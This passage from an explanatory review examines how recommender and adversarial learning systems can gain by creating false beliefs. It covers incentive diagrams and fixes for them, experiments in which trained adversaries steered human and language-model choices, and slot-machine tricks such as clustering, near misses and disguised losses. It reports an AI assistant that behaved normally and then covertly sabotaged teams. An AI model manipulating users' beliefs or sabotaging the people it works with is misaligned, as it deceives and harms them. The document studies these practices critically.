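A profitable belief may not last, because players who sometimes play without the charm can find out that it is useless. If this reduced the share of believers from 40% to 10%, the advantage of the misleading display would fall from 20 cents to 5. Complaints could also eliminate the advantage. If one player in a hundred complained and each complaint cost the company $25, the average cost would be 25 cents per player, which is more than even the original 20-cent advantage. But this changes what the bandit learns only if the company subtracts the cost from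 the reward. If the customer service department pays it from a separate budget, the bandit still records 70 cents for the misleading display against 50 for the alternative.

Users who hold these beliefs may see little reason to complain, since they feel in control. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue from psychology that a person can still feel in control while their actual control shrinks.

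### Finding the incentive with a diagram

A *causal influence diagram* shows which variables a system could gain by influencing. It has a node for the system's decision, a node for its reward and nodes for whatever else matters, with arrows from causes to effects. For the invented game, the main path is

display → belief → rounds played → revenue

The display may also directly affect the number of rounds played, because one display may be faster or more fun than the other.

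*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an *instrumental control incentive*, which roughly means that influencing a variable is a means to more reward. The test is a thought experiment in which players see the misleading display but have the beliefs the honest one would have given them. If this changes the expected revenue, here from 70 cents to 50, there is an incentive to control the belief. If the misleading display earned more only because it was faster, revenue would stay at 70 cents and there would be no such incentive.

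Everitt and colleagues prove that the arrows alone are enough to tell whether this is possible. If no path leads from the decision through the variable to the reward, the system has no incentive to control the variable, whatever the numbers are. If such a path exists, the system would have an incentive for at least some values of those numbers. This is useful to an auditor who knows how a product works but lacks its data.

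Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. It doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and whoever draws the diagram must already know what causes what. In the invented game, psychologists would have to establish that the display affects belief, as the arrow between them assumes. The test also misses side effects, so a display chosen because it is fast could create false beliefs even if those beliefs earned no reward.

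### Removing the incentive

The diagram also suggests fixing this by changing the reward so that it no longer depends on the belief. Everitt and colleagues discuss a recommender that might change users' opinions to get more clicks. They propose rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. Changing a user's mind would then not increase the system's reward, but showing posts that suit the user's existing interests still would.

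The model must predict how the user would have responded had earlier posts not influenced them. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) suggests training the model on data from users who each saw only one post. It also warns that this remedy may fail if another variable that still affects the reward is a proxy for the one removed.

This remedy would only partly work for beliefs about cause. Opinions may change over weeks of reading, so a user's response to a single post is roughly what the original user would do. But a misleading display can create a false belief and immediately influence the user's response. For example, someone may click on a fake countdown clock because of a belief the clock has just created. A model trained on single displays would treat that click as the original user's choice. To avoid this, the company would have to predict what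 people would do if they saw the display without believing what it suggests.

Some of users' original beliefs are also false. A system rewarded according to those beliefs would still gain by offering lucky numbers to people who already believed in them, and would gain nothing by correcting that belief. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with a therapy chatbot that maximizes what a user valued at the start. If the user began by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot might keep encouraging those patterns.

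*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) offers a more general version of the remedy. The designers mark some part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by manipulating it. They then reward the system only for effects that don't pass through that part. In the game, the system's reward for each display would be the revenue that display would bring if players had the beliefs that the honest display produces. Both displays would score 50 cents, so the misleading one would have no advantage.

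Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, which is worth 10 points, and the long path is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path, while an agent trained by the new method takes the long one. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent trained by the new method takes the short path too. By the same logic, a game trained this way would not create false beliefs for profit but could still use those that players already had.

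The system could also create these beliefs by accident. Suppose the misleading display is slightly more fun, and this alone is worth 5 cents per player. The display would then score 55 cents against 50, so the system would choose it, and 40% of players would still become believers. Farquhar and colleagues note that their method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that ordinary side effects are unlikely to do harm. Beliefs about cause and effect don't seem stable, since frequent wins are enough to create an illusion of control in the laboratory. Farquhar and colleagues also say that beliefs can be hard to observe, which makes the method difficult to apply.

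A better reference point might be a player who knows the true odds. The system would then earn reward only for the play it could expect from someone with w = 0, so it could not gain by creating a false belief or using an existing one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for systems that can influence people, including one based on a single "correct" set of preferences. They object that choosing that set requires a value judgement. This objection is weaker for beliefs about a game of chance, because the operator knows the true odds, but someone still has to estimate how informed players would behave.

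Another of the eight objectives allows only policies that the user would consider at least as good as no intervention, whatever their state of mind. It would rule out the misleading display if an informed player objected to it. But it might also prevent the system from correcting a player's mistaken belief if the player would rather not know. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

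In the invented game, a company that rewarded its software for informed play would give up 20 of every 70 cents it could earn with the misleading display. It would have little commercial reason to do so unless deceiving players lost it at least as much money in some other way.

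## Experiments in which algorithms steered people's choices

The invented game shows why software might learn to use a false belief, but its players' choices simply follow from its arithmetic. Several research teams have tested algorithms on real people to see how far the timing of rewards alone can steer their choices. Most of these experiments use the same simple task.

### The task

In each of 100 trials, a participant clicks one of two squares on a screen, then sees a smiley face if the click earned a cent or a sad face if it earned nothing. Before each click, an algorithm decides whether to put a reward on both squares, one of them, or neither. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session. Its goal is to make the participant click one of the squares, called the target, as often as possible. The participant doesn't know about the target or the 25-reward rule and never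 sees what the other square held.

Someone who clicks only the left square or only the right earns exactly 25 cents, and someone who picks at random earns 25 cents on average. The totals therefore give no reason to prefer either square, but the timing can matter a lot. A participant who knew where every reward was could earn up to 50 cents.

In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) introduced this version of the task for a competition. By their count, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place the rewards in advance. The feedback is always truthful, so an algorithm can mislead people only by choosing when and where each reward is available. Other researchers have used false feedback. In one experiment in *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, people chose repeatedly between two lotteries and learned even from sources they knew were completely unreliable.

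### Training an adversary on an imitation of people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used reinforcement learning to train an algorithm, which they call the adversary, for this task. This takes far more sessions than people could reasonably provide, so they first built a model that imitates people's choices and trained the adversary on it.

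The imitation is a recurrent neural network, which keeps an internal state, a short list of numbers that summarizes the session so far. After each trial the network receives the last choice and its result, updates its state, and gives a probability for each of the two possible next choices. Dezfouli and colleagues trained it on the sessions of 484 people who had done the task without an adversary. Training made the following quantity as small as possible, summed over all people and trials:

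loss = −Σ log(probability the network gave to the choice the person made)

A trial adds 0.22 to the loss if the network gave the person's actual choice a probability of 80%, and 1.61 if it gave 20%. Of the network sizes that Dezfouli and colleagues tried, ten units worked best, so the imitation summarizes a person's whole session in ten numbers.

Dezfouli and colleagues then froze the imitation and trained the adversary against it. On each trial, the adversary receives the imitation's internal state and choice probabilities, the trial number, and the number of rewards already assigned to each side. It then assigns a reward to both sides, the target only, the other side only, or neither. It earns a point whenever the imitation chooses the target. To enforce the 25-reward rule, the program blocks further rewards on a side that has already had 25, and forces them when just enough trials remain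 to reach 25. They tried 18 combinations of training settings, with up to 900,000 training steps each, and kept the adversary that did best over 2,000 simulated sessions.

Finally, they tested the adversary on 157 new people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The imitation no longer made choices but received each person's clicks and results as input, and the adversary used the imitation's internal state as a running summary of that person. On average, people chose the target in 70% of trials, compared with 76.4% for the imitation earlier.

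Dezfouli and colleagues compared the 70% with an even split, not with a control group that had no adversary. An even split still seems a fair baseline, because *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed the earlier data from 484 people and found no significant preference for either side (p = 0.07).

The adversary also seems to have learned something specific to people. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against simulated players that used *Q-learning*, a standard formula that keeps a running estimate of each option's reward and tends to choose the option with the higher estimate. This adversary steered Q-learners to its target option in 73.4% of choices, but steered the model that imitated people there in only 58.1%. The adversary trained on the model that imitated people succeeded in only 55.2% of Q-learners' choices.

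### Hiding the other side's rewards

To find out how the adversary worked, Dezfouli and colleagues examined simulated sessions against the imitation. In one, the adversary first gave a run of rewards on the target. Once the imitation was consistently choosing the target, the adversary placed rewards on the other side when the imitation was unlikely to choose it, which used up those rewards without the imitation finding them. Meanwhile, the adversary rewarded the target only occasionally, which saved rewards for later and hardly weakened the preference. When the imitation chose the other side, a short burst of target rewards brought it back.

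When someone has a 90% chance of choosing the target, they have a 10% chance of finding a reward placed on the other side. If the adversary could place all 25 of the other side's rewards at such moments, the person would find 2.5 of them on average, compared with 12.5 for someone who chose at random.

In another simulated session, the imitation tended to try the other side, get no reward, and return to the target on the next trial. The adversary learned to put a reward on the other side on that next trial, so the imitation kept choosing that side one trial too early.

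Dezfouli and colleagues supplied the four actions, the 25-reward rule and the points for target choices, and the adversary found these tactics in training. It had more freedom than a bandit that picks between two finished displays, because it could build a different sequence of rewards for each person. Unlike Tian and colleagues' robot, it had no explicit model of what people believed, and the imitation of people learned only to predict clicks.

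### Lapses of attention and misplaced trust

Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method on two other tasks. In the first, people watched a series of 350 shapes. They had to press the space bar for a common shape, such as an orange circle, and do nothing for a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The rare shape made up 10% of the series, and the adversary controlled only when it appeared. The adversary was trained on a model that imitated 770 people, and then set the order of shapes for 139 new people. They made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the shapes in random order. Both averages exclude anyone who made 32 or more errors.

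The adversary placed more of the rare shapes late in the session, when people in the training data had made more mistakes. It still spread them out, probably because a cluster at the end would have made people more alert. The adversary exploited lapses of attention, and mistaken beliefs about cause and effect played no obvious part in this result.

The other task was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and hands any part of them to a trustee. The experimenters triple that part, and the trustee decides how much to return. For example, if the investor hands over 10 units, the trustee receives 30 and can return 10 to leave both players with 20. People played the investor and earned a cent per unit, while the adversary played the trustee. The adversary's imitation of investors was based on 232 people whose trustee had repaid them at random.

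Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to maximize its own earnings and another to equalize the two players' earnings. The earnings-maximizing adversary, tested on 209 people, began with generous repayments, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than the random trustee or the equalizing adversary. The equalizing adversary, tested on 155 people, left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than the other two did.

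### A competition and a pattern

Dan and Loewenstein held their competition to find out whether designers can steer people better with mathematical models than with psychological rules of thumb. They call designers who use rules of thumb *choice architects*. An architect might put the target's rewards at the start and the other side's at the end, reasoning that first impressions count. A *choice engineer* has a computer search for the reward schedule that works best on a mathematical model of how people learn.

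When Dan and Loewenstein tried this on simulated Q-learners, the architect's schedule, which followed a simple rule, got 55% of choices and the engineer's got 64%. But a schedule engineered for a different model of learning got only 53% from the same Q-learners, slightly less than the architect's.

Entrants could submit a *static* schedule, with every reward fixed in advance, or a *dynamic* one, a program that placed each reward based on the participant's earlier choices. The organizers tested the entries on 3,521 people, using a bandit method to assign each person to one entry.

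The strongest preference came from a dynamic entry called RaCaS, for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick". Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, explain that they expected people to value regularity for its own sake. As long as a participant kept clicking the target, it paid at regular intervals that changed over the session:

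| Trials | The target pays on |
|---|---|
| 1–11 | every 2nd click |
| 12–25 | every 3rd click |
| 26–40 | every 4th click |
| 41–60 | every 5th click |
| 61–80 | every 4th click |
| 81–100 | every 3rd click |

A click on the other side suspended the pattern until the participant had committed to the target again. After ten unrewarded clicks in a row, the program switched to an easier version. The program put rewards on the other side only at the end of the session or in trials when the target was also due to give one. A participant following the pattern had the most reason to click the target in those trials, and so was unlikely to find the other side's rewards.

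RaCaS got 69.8% of choices from 262 participants. Its designers had entered two slightly different versions, which reached 70.4% and 69.2%.

Under RaCaS, participants who split their clicks fairly evenly, with 40% to 60% on the target, found 28 rewards on average, and the rest found 24.6. Part of this gap follows from the rules, since someone who clicks only the target can't find more than 25. People who kept trying both sides also had a better chance of finding the rewards that RaCaS had left on the other side for the final trials. Overall, RaCaS participants did no better than if they had clicked at random. Under the other algorithms, participants with an even split found 30.6 rewards and the rest found 28.6, so RaCaS left people at least three cents worse off.

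### Mathematical models or psychological insight

The competition's organizers and the designers of RaCaS drew opposite conclusions from the results. In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) conclude that choice engineering was the most successful approach. According to *Beyond intuition* (2025), a Hebrew University press release about their paper, the best schedule came from CATIE, a model Plonsky designed with a colleague, and beat those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. CATIE combines several tendencies, such as following trends, repeating earlier choices and exploring. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues stress that their hand-designed algorithm beat all the other entries, and conclude that designers can turn qualitative insights about people into effective algorithms.

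Both can be right about who won, because the organizers' claim seems to concern the static track and RaCaS competed in the dynamic one. But comparing results across the tracks can't show whether models or insights work better. A dynamic program receives each participant's choices but can ignore them and follow a fixed schedule, so a well-designed one should do at least as well as any static schedule. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, participants chose the target 64% of the time under the best static schedule and 70% under a dynamic one. RaCaS beat the best static entry by about five percentage points. Its access to participants' choices could explain that entire lead, without any special attraction to patterns.

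The static track doesn't clearly favour models either. The designers of RaCaS also entered static schedules based on intuition. *Behind RaCaS*, an article about the project by one of the designers, reports that the best of these got about 64% and did not differ significantly from the static winner. The press release calls CATIE's advantage over intuition significant, perhaps because it compares CATIE with the intuitive schedules as a group.

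The adversary trained by Dezfouli and colleagues was not part of the competition, but it did the same task. It was dynamic, used a model learned from data, and reached 70%, almost exactly the same as RaCaS. Individual results under RaCaS had a standard deviation of about 17 points, so with groups of this size even a two-point gap could easily be chance. The two experiments also recruited their participants separately. Still, they suggest that a learning system can steer people about as well as a clever human design, even without being given a theory of why people choose as they do.

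A better test of the attraction to patterns would compare RaCaS with a program that has access to the same choices and gives rewards just as often, but at irregular intervals. If people preferred the target just as strongly, regularity would not explain their preference.

### Which belief was false

Neither study measured what participants believed. Dezfouli and colleagues recorded clicks, key presses and investments. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people liked the target because it was predictable, because they felt in control, or because correct predictions directly reinforced their choices. They suggest asking participants how much control they felt and whether they could reproduce the pattern.

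RaCaS produced a real pattern, though it may look like a device for creating the illusion of one. A participant who thought that every third click on the target earned a reward was right, as long as that stage lasted and they kept choosing the target. Participants also had some real control, because their clicks decided whether the pattern continued.

If participants held a false belief, it was about the other side, which they may have thought held fewer rewards than the target, although both held 25. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that a typical participant found about 19 rewards in 70 clicks on the target (27%) and 6 or 7 in 30 clicks on the other side (about 22%). Participants therefore saw a contingency of around five percentage points in favour of the target, although the contingency in the assigned rewards was zero. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues call the participants'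 impression a "false estimate of reality", based on incomplete evidence.

Even that estimate was partly correct. For most of the session, participants who left the target usually found nothing, because RaCaS put few rewards where they would see them. The clearest mistake was to expect this to continue. Near the end, the remaining rewards were often concentrated on the other side, and participants who assumed it would stay empty missed them. Someone who knew the whole program would have chosen the target for most of the session and then switched.

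But participants could have preferred the target without believing anything false. Perhaps they simply repeated what had recently paid. Repetition may also strengthen a preference by itself. The model in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* includes a bias towards each option that changes after every choice, whatever the result:

new bias = old bias + rate × (1 − old bias) for the chosen option
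new bias = old bias + rate × (0 − old bias) for the other option

With a rate of 0.1, for example, ten clicks in a row on the same square would raise its bias from 0 to 0.65, even if none earned a reward. An early run of rewards could start this habit, which would then take fewer rewards to maintain.

The trust game offers better evidence of a false belief. The people in the training data played with a trustee who repaid at random, so one generous repayment did not predict another. Even so, they tended to invest more after a generous repayment. The selfish adversary profited from this by repaying generously at first and keeping more later. If its investors took the early repayments as a sign of later ones, the adversary had learned to exploit a false belief. But they may instead have been returning a favour, and nobody asked them what they expected.

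The only hints of what people thought during the 100-choice task are anecdotal. *Behind RaCaS* quotes colleagues who tried out the static schedules in the laboratory as saying "I think I've figured out the logic" and "I know how to get the rewards". No click could change a static schedule, so anyone who thought their clicks caused later rewards had an illusion of control. But some may only have noticed, correctly, that one side gave more rewards at the start.

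Researchers could test the role of belief directly by asking all participants, halfway through the session, how many rewards they thought each side held in total, and then telling half of them that each side had 25. If the preference depended on a false belief about the totals, the participants who learned the truth should try the other side more often. If it was mainly a habit, the information should make little difference.

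### Small stakes and imperfect imitations

In both studies, people received $0.40 for taking part, plus a cent for each reward, so the gap between 28 and 24.6 rewards cost them 3.4 cents. With so little at stake, many participants may not have explored carefully, and they had only 100 clicks. People might look harder for hidden rewards if they had more to lose, and they would have more time to find them over weeks of play. The 100-choice experiments also measured which of two free options people chose, not whether they played longer or spent more of their own money, which is usually what a company wants.

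In other ways, the task was difficult for the algorithms, which had to give both sides the same number of rewards and started each session with no data on the participant. A commercial system may have months of data on each user and need not treat its options equally. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues regard 69.8% as a lower limit on what their approach could achieve, because they set several details of RaCaS arbitrarily. They accept, however, that it might work less well outside the laboratory.

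A learned adversary also depends on how well its imitation predicts people's choices. The predictions become less reliable as the adversary steers the imitation into situations that are rare in the human data. Dezfouli and colleagues chose a small network partly to limit this problem. The problem may be one reason people chose the target less often than the imitation did, though the two groups of people may also have differed.

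*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes a related problem with Centaur, a language model trained on human choices from many psychology experiments. People often repeat their choices, so a rule that repeats the last choice with a fixed probability can predict them reasonably well. But if that rule makes all the choices in a session, rewards have no effect on what it chooses. When Centaur made all the choices, it sometimes switched between the options in a way that looked random. An adversary trained against such an imitation might learn strategies that don't work on people.

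### Later experiments

Nobody seems to have published a direct repetition of the 2020 bandit experiment with new people. Zhang and colleagues repeated it with language models in place of people, and trained a separate imitation and adversary for each model. The models, which newer ones have since replaced, chose the target this often:

| Model | Without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
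| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

Three of the four were much easier to steer than people. Without an adversary, those three usually settled on one option soon after it had produced a reward and rarely left it, even after many losses. GPT-3.5 switched more often and was harder to steer. The results show that the method works on very different kinds of decision-makers, but they are not evidence about human beliefs.

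*Learning to Lie* (2025) reports an experiment in which 25 teams of people worked with an AI assistant. The assistant behaved normally for ten rounds, then tried to lower the team's score for the next fifteen. For 13 teams, it planned its attacks using a model of human behaviour learned from data, and the teams scored significantly worse than predicted from their first ten rounds. For the other 12, it used a model based on psychological theory, and the drop was not significant (p = 0.12). The difference between the two attacks was significant, which suggests that models learned from data work better for planning such attacks, though the number of teams was small.

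*Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, examines how people's choices change under such adversaries and proposes a method for detecting them. The researchers fitted very small neural networks to behaviour in the 100-choice task and the shape task, and worked out where a person's preference would settle if an option repeatedly gave no reward. In the 100-choice task, the preference settled at −0.24 in ordinary sessions and +1.11 in sessions with an adversary. If these figures are log-odds of choosing the option again, they correspond to probabilities of about 44% and 75%, so people facing the adversary would tend to stay with an option that had stopped rewarding them.

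About 36% of the people resisted the adversary, and they had been nearly indifferent between the options beforehand. George and colleagues could predict much of the variation in susceptibility from people's earlier, ordinary choices (a correlation of −0.60). A company with records of normal play might identify susceptible players in the same way.

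## Slot machines and online betting

Researchers have studied slot machines longer than any other product whose display might support false beliefs about chance. People designed the features described here, but software can also learn from the detailed records that online betting companies keep on each customer.

### How a slot machine turns a random number into a picture

A mechanical slot machine with three reels of 22 positions each has 22 × 22 × 22 = 10,648 possible results. A jackpot that requires one particular position on every reel comes up once in 10,648 spins on average, and the owner can't make it rarer without building bigger reels.

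*Slot Machines* (Harrigan, 2007) describes a way around this limit that Inge Telnaes patented in 1984. For each reel, a computer draws a random number from a longer list, known as a *virtual reel*. A table matches each number to the position where the physical reel will stop. Some positions have many numbers and others only one, so the positions are not equally likely. Telnaes wrote that designers could use this to make a machine "perceived to present greater chances of payoff than it actually has".

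In one game, a high-paying symbol takes up 2 of the 22 positions on the physical reel (9.1%) but only 2 of the 64 numbers on the virtual reel (3.1%). Anyone who judges the odds by watching the physical reel turn will think the symbol is about three times as likely as it is.

Designers can also give extra numbers to the blank spaces on either side of a jackpot symbol, a technique known as *clustering*. Harrigan gives an example with a virtual reel of 72 numbers. The jackpot symbol has one number and the blanks next to it have five each. An ordinary reel with 22 equally likely positions gives quite different results:

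| Where the jackpot symbol stops | Ordinary reel | Clustered virtual reel |
|---|---|---|
| On the winning line | 1 in 22 (4.5%) | 1 in 72 (1.4%) |
| Just above or below it | 2 in 22 (9.1%) | 10 in 72 (13.9%) |

With clustering, the player sees the symbol slightly more often, but it lands on the line less than a third as often. If all three reels worked like this, the player would see a jackpot symbol on every reel about once in 280 spins, but all three would land on the line together once in 373,248 spins.

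The industry understood the effect early. At a Nevada hearing in 1983, a lawyer for the manufacturer IGT said that making jackpot symbols appear mostly off the payline was "false advertising". He added that IGT would want to offer the feature if the state allowed it, because it would be a competitive advantage. By the end of the decade, a state official testified that manufacturers were using the technique, known as clustering. Competition between companies had spread it without any learning algorithm.

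Another manufacturer, Universal, went further with machines that first determined whether the player had won. After a loss, they picked a losing combination to display from a table, often one with jackpot symbols on the payline. Nevada ruled this practice unacceptable in 1989 but allowed near misses above and below the payline (Harrigan, 2008, *Slot Machine Structural Characteristics*). A learning system could have used Universal's design to try different losing combinations on different players without changing the odds or increasing payouts.

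### Near misses

A basketball player can learn something useful about the next throw from one that hits the rim. Slot machine players may take a near miss as a sign that a win is coming or that they are getting better at the game, but they can't learn anything from it.

Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009), in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, tested the effect of near-misses with a simple two-reel machine. In each round, either the player or the computer chose one of six pictures on the left reel. The right reel then spun, and the player won 50 pence if it stopped at the same picture. The reel stopped at a match in one round out of six, one place away from a match in two, and further away in the other three.

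Forty volunteers rated the rounds as they played. When they had chosen the picture themselves, they found near misses less pleasant than other losses but had a stronger desire to keep playing after them. Near misses did not increase this desire when the computer had chosen. The effect came mainly from rounds in which the picture stopped just past the line rather than just short of it. Volunteers also rated their chances higher before the spin if they had chosen the picture, although the odds were the same. Clark and colleagues suggest that people take a near miss as a sign of growing skill, which makes sense only if they made the choice.

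Another 15 people played 180 rounds each in a brain scanner. Two areas that responded to wins, the ventral striatum and the insula, also responded more to near misses than to other losses. This was true regardless of who had chosen the picture, so activity there is not a sign of an illusion of control. A third area, in the anterior cingulate cortex, responded differently depending on who had chosen.

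Dixon and colleagues had 132 casino gamblers play two sessions of 250 spins on a simulated machine, then asked them what they thought a near miss meant, which Clark and colleagues did not ask. Of the 125 who answered, 16% agreed that near misses reflected their skill and showed that they had been close to winning, and 11% agreed that a near miss meant a win was imminent. Those who agreed more strongly also tended to have more severe gambling problems, though the correlations were weak (about 0.2). Everyone had seen near misses, so the answers can't show whether near misses created these beliefs.

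The simulated machine produced two kinds of near miss equally often. In one, the parts of a stereo system almost lined up, each with its own sound. In the other, the symbols that almost lined up were gramophones, which blended in with the other symbols. Players sweated more and pressed the spin button harder after a stereo near miss than after an ordinary loss, but not after a gramophone near miss. A near miss apparently has little effect unless sounds and pictures draw attention to it, and software could easily vary both.

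It is much less clear whether near misses make people play for longer. Barton, Yazdani and colleagues (2017) reviewed 51 studies, 41 of them on near misses, in *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*. Nine found that near misses made people more motivated to play or more persistent. Three found longer sessions, but three others found no effect on how many times people played. One found larger bets after near misses, one found smaller bets and one found no difference. Barton and colleagues concluded that near misses encourage play, but the studies differed too much for them to calculate an average effect.

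Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019) re-examined the most cited experiments in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* and found them unconvincing. In one, by Côté and colleagues, a machine stopped paying out after 48 rounds, and people who continued to see near misses played longer than people who did not. But in the first 48 rounds, all nine wins had come right after a near miss, and there had been only 12 near misses, so 75% of them preceded a win. Players who expected to win after a near miss had therefore learned a rule that usually held during those rounds.

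In another well-known experiment, Kassinove and Schare gave three groups near misses in 15%, 30% or 45% of rounds, then removed both wins and near misses. The groups played on for an average of 6, 10 and 7 rounds, respectively. Individual players varied so much (standard deviations of 8 to 11 rounds) that these averages are not reliable evidence that a rate of about 30% keeps people playing longest. It would also be odd for near misses to matter most after they have stopped. When Ghezzi and colleagues tried to repeat the result, only one of their three experiments showed an effect, and the most effective rate was 66%.

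Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own test, in which students played a game with three coloured circles for 300 rounds and won a fifth of the time. After that, nobody could win. Some players got near misses in place of the wins, and others got losses in which the first circle already failed to match. Among the 178 students still playing when the wins stopped, the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they continued (p = 0.15).

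The data favoured no difference by only about 2.4 to 1, so near misses may still have had a modest effect. Unlike in a casino, players made an average profit of 3 cents a round until the wins stopped, because a round cost 5 cents and a win paid 40. A further experiment with pigeons cast doubt on the method. The birds clearly treated one signal as a sign of food, but it did not make them persist longer once the food had stopped.

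More recent evidence supports the idea that near misses affect the next spin. *The near-miss effect in online slot machine gambling* (Palmer, Ferrari and Clark, 2024) tested hypotheses registered in advance on groups of 148 to 172 people, who played a simulated machine online. After near misses, people were keener to continue, started the next spin sooner and bet more than after other losses. But they rated near misses as more pleasant than other losses, the opposite of what Clark had found in 2009. If near misses can motivate people even when they feel more pleasant than other losses, frustration can't be the whole explanation.

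Larger and faster bets would earn a casino more per hour even if sessions were no longer, but they aren't evidence that players held a false belief. One way to find out whether players did is to change what near misses mean to them. Grant and Provost (2025), in *Derived Relations and Attentional Bias for Near-Misses in Slot Machines*, trained 24 recreational gamblers to associate near misses with either the word "loss" or the word "almost". Afterwards, those who had learned "loss" spent less time looking at near misses. They also cite an earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which people who had learned "almost" were more likely to choose a machine with near misses. How people interpret a near miss can therefore influence their behaviour, though associating it with a word is not the same as believing that a win is coming.

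### Stop buttons

Few of the gamblers Dixon and colleagues surveyed believed that the stop button made wins more likely. On a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), the 34 who preferred the game with the button averaged 1.71, slightly on the side of disagreement. The others averaged 0.87.

In the session with the button, players pulled about 25% harder to start the next spin, and their skin responses, a measure of arousal, were about 11% larger. Dixon and colleagues suggest that players were straining to stop the reels at the right moment. That may be true of some, but these are averages for a group that mostly rejected the belief. The extra force could instead come from a more hectic way of playing, since the researchers told everyone to use the button on every spin, and players used the same device to start and stop the reels.

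If the button gives players a sense of control, near misses should be especially arousing when they use it, but the skin responses to near misses and ordinary losses differed more in the session without the button. The pauses fit the prediction better. With the button, but not without it, players paused longer after stereo near misses than after ordinary losses.

The gamblers in Chu and colleagues' experiment, described in the first section, could use the button as they liked, and those who believed in it did not press it significantly more often. Scores on a questionnaire about gambling beliefs in general also did not predict how often they pressed it (a correlation of −0.09). In a pilot group of 30 students, the six who believed in the button pressed it 115 times on average, compared with 77 for the rest, but the difference was not significant in so small a group.

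Chu and colleagues have stronger evidence on speed, because it comes from thousands of spins. After most kinds of result, players started the next spin sooner if they had just used the button. Pressing it also shortens the spin. Harrigan and Dixon, in *PAR Sheets, probabilities, and slot machine play*, studied machines in Ontario, where constant use of the button could double the pace from 1,200 to 2,400 spins an hour.

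The stop button can be profitable just because it speeds up play. Chu's machine took 45 cents a spin and paid back 90.1% on average, so each spin cost the player about 4.5 cents. That comes to $28 an hour at 10.5 spins a minute, the pace of the people who never used the button, and $44 an hour at 16.6 spins a minute, the pace of the three heaviest users. A system that maximized revenue per hour could therefore learn to offer a stop button even if no player had any illusion about it.

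The share of players who believe the button can influence the game varies between studies: 13.6% in Ontario, 48% in the study by Chu and colleagues, and 87% in the older experiment by Ladouceur and Sévigny. Chu and colleagues suggest that the notices on Ontario's machines may explain the low figure there. The studies also asked different questions. Dixon and colleagues asked whether the button made wins more likely, while Chu and colleagues counted anyone who saw some way to influence the game and mentioned the button.

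### Losses disguised as wins

Players can bet on many lines at once on a modern slot machine. Barton and colleagues give the example of someone who bets 5 credits on each of 15 lines, 75 in all, and gets 30 back. The player has lost 45 credits, but the machine plays the same kind of music and animation as for a real win. *Harrigan presentation to the 2010 NH Gambling Commission* (2012) puts the share of "wins" that are really losses at about 60%, depending on the bet.

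The simulator that Dixon and colleagues used, which they modelled on a commercial machine, produced these results in every 250 spins:

| Result | Spins | Winning sounds and pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Real win | 35 (14%) | Yes |
| Loss disguised as a win | 67 (27%) | Yes |
| Ordinary loss | 148 (59%) | No |

Players therefore got winning sounds on 41% of spins but came out ahead on only 14%.

Barton and colleagues found five studies in which players overestimated how often they had won. In two of these, the error depended on how many disguised losses players had experienced, and two studies linked it to the sounds. This evidence is more consistent than the evidence on near misses, but it comes from far fewer experiments.

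The evidence is mixed on whether people respond to a disguised loss as they do to a win. Gamblers in Chu's study paused longer after disguised losses than after ordinary ones, as people also do after wins. *Losses disguised as wins evoke the reward-positivity event-related potential* reports that disguised losses produce a brain response associated with reward. But in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, disguised losses produced no larger skin responses than ordinary ones. Players prefer machines with many lines, and those at high risk of gambling problems prefer them more strongly, but such machines also differ in other ways, so disguised losses may not explain the preference.

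Players can overestimate how often they win without holding a mistaken causal belief. They could think they win 40% of the time and still know that it is all luck. But frequent outcomes strengthen illusions of control in the laboratory, and disguised losses make apparent wins more frequent. A player who pressed the stop button on 200 of the 250 spins would on average hear winning sounds after about 82 of those presses, but really win after only 28. If players learn from the sounds, disguised losses almost triple the number of times a press seems to be followed by a win.

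### Hot and cold machines

Disguised losses could also help players see patterns that don't exist. The neuroscientist Jan Peters proposed an explanation in a 2025 paper, which combined earlier findings and theories but reported no new experiment. According to the University of Cologne's *How the design of online slot machines affects gambling problems*, Peters starts from the idea that people explain what they observe by inferring hidden, or *latent*, states of the world. This is usually sensible. A fisherman who catches nothing all morning may rightly conclude that the fish have moved. A slot machine has no such states, but players may still decide that it is "hot" or "cold".

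Suppose a player thinks that a hot machine gives winning sounds on 60% of spins and a cold one on 20%, and begins with no idea which kind this is. Three of the first four spins bring winning sounds. The player's reasoning would then be

probability of "hot" = (0.6³ × 0.4) ÷ (0.6³ × 0.4 + 0.2³ × 0.8) = 0.93

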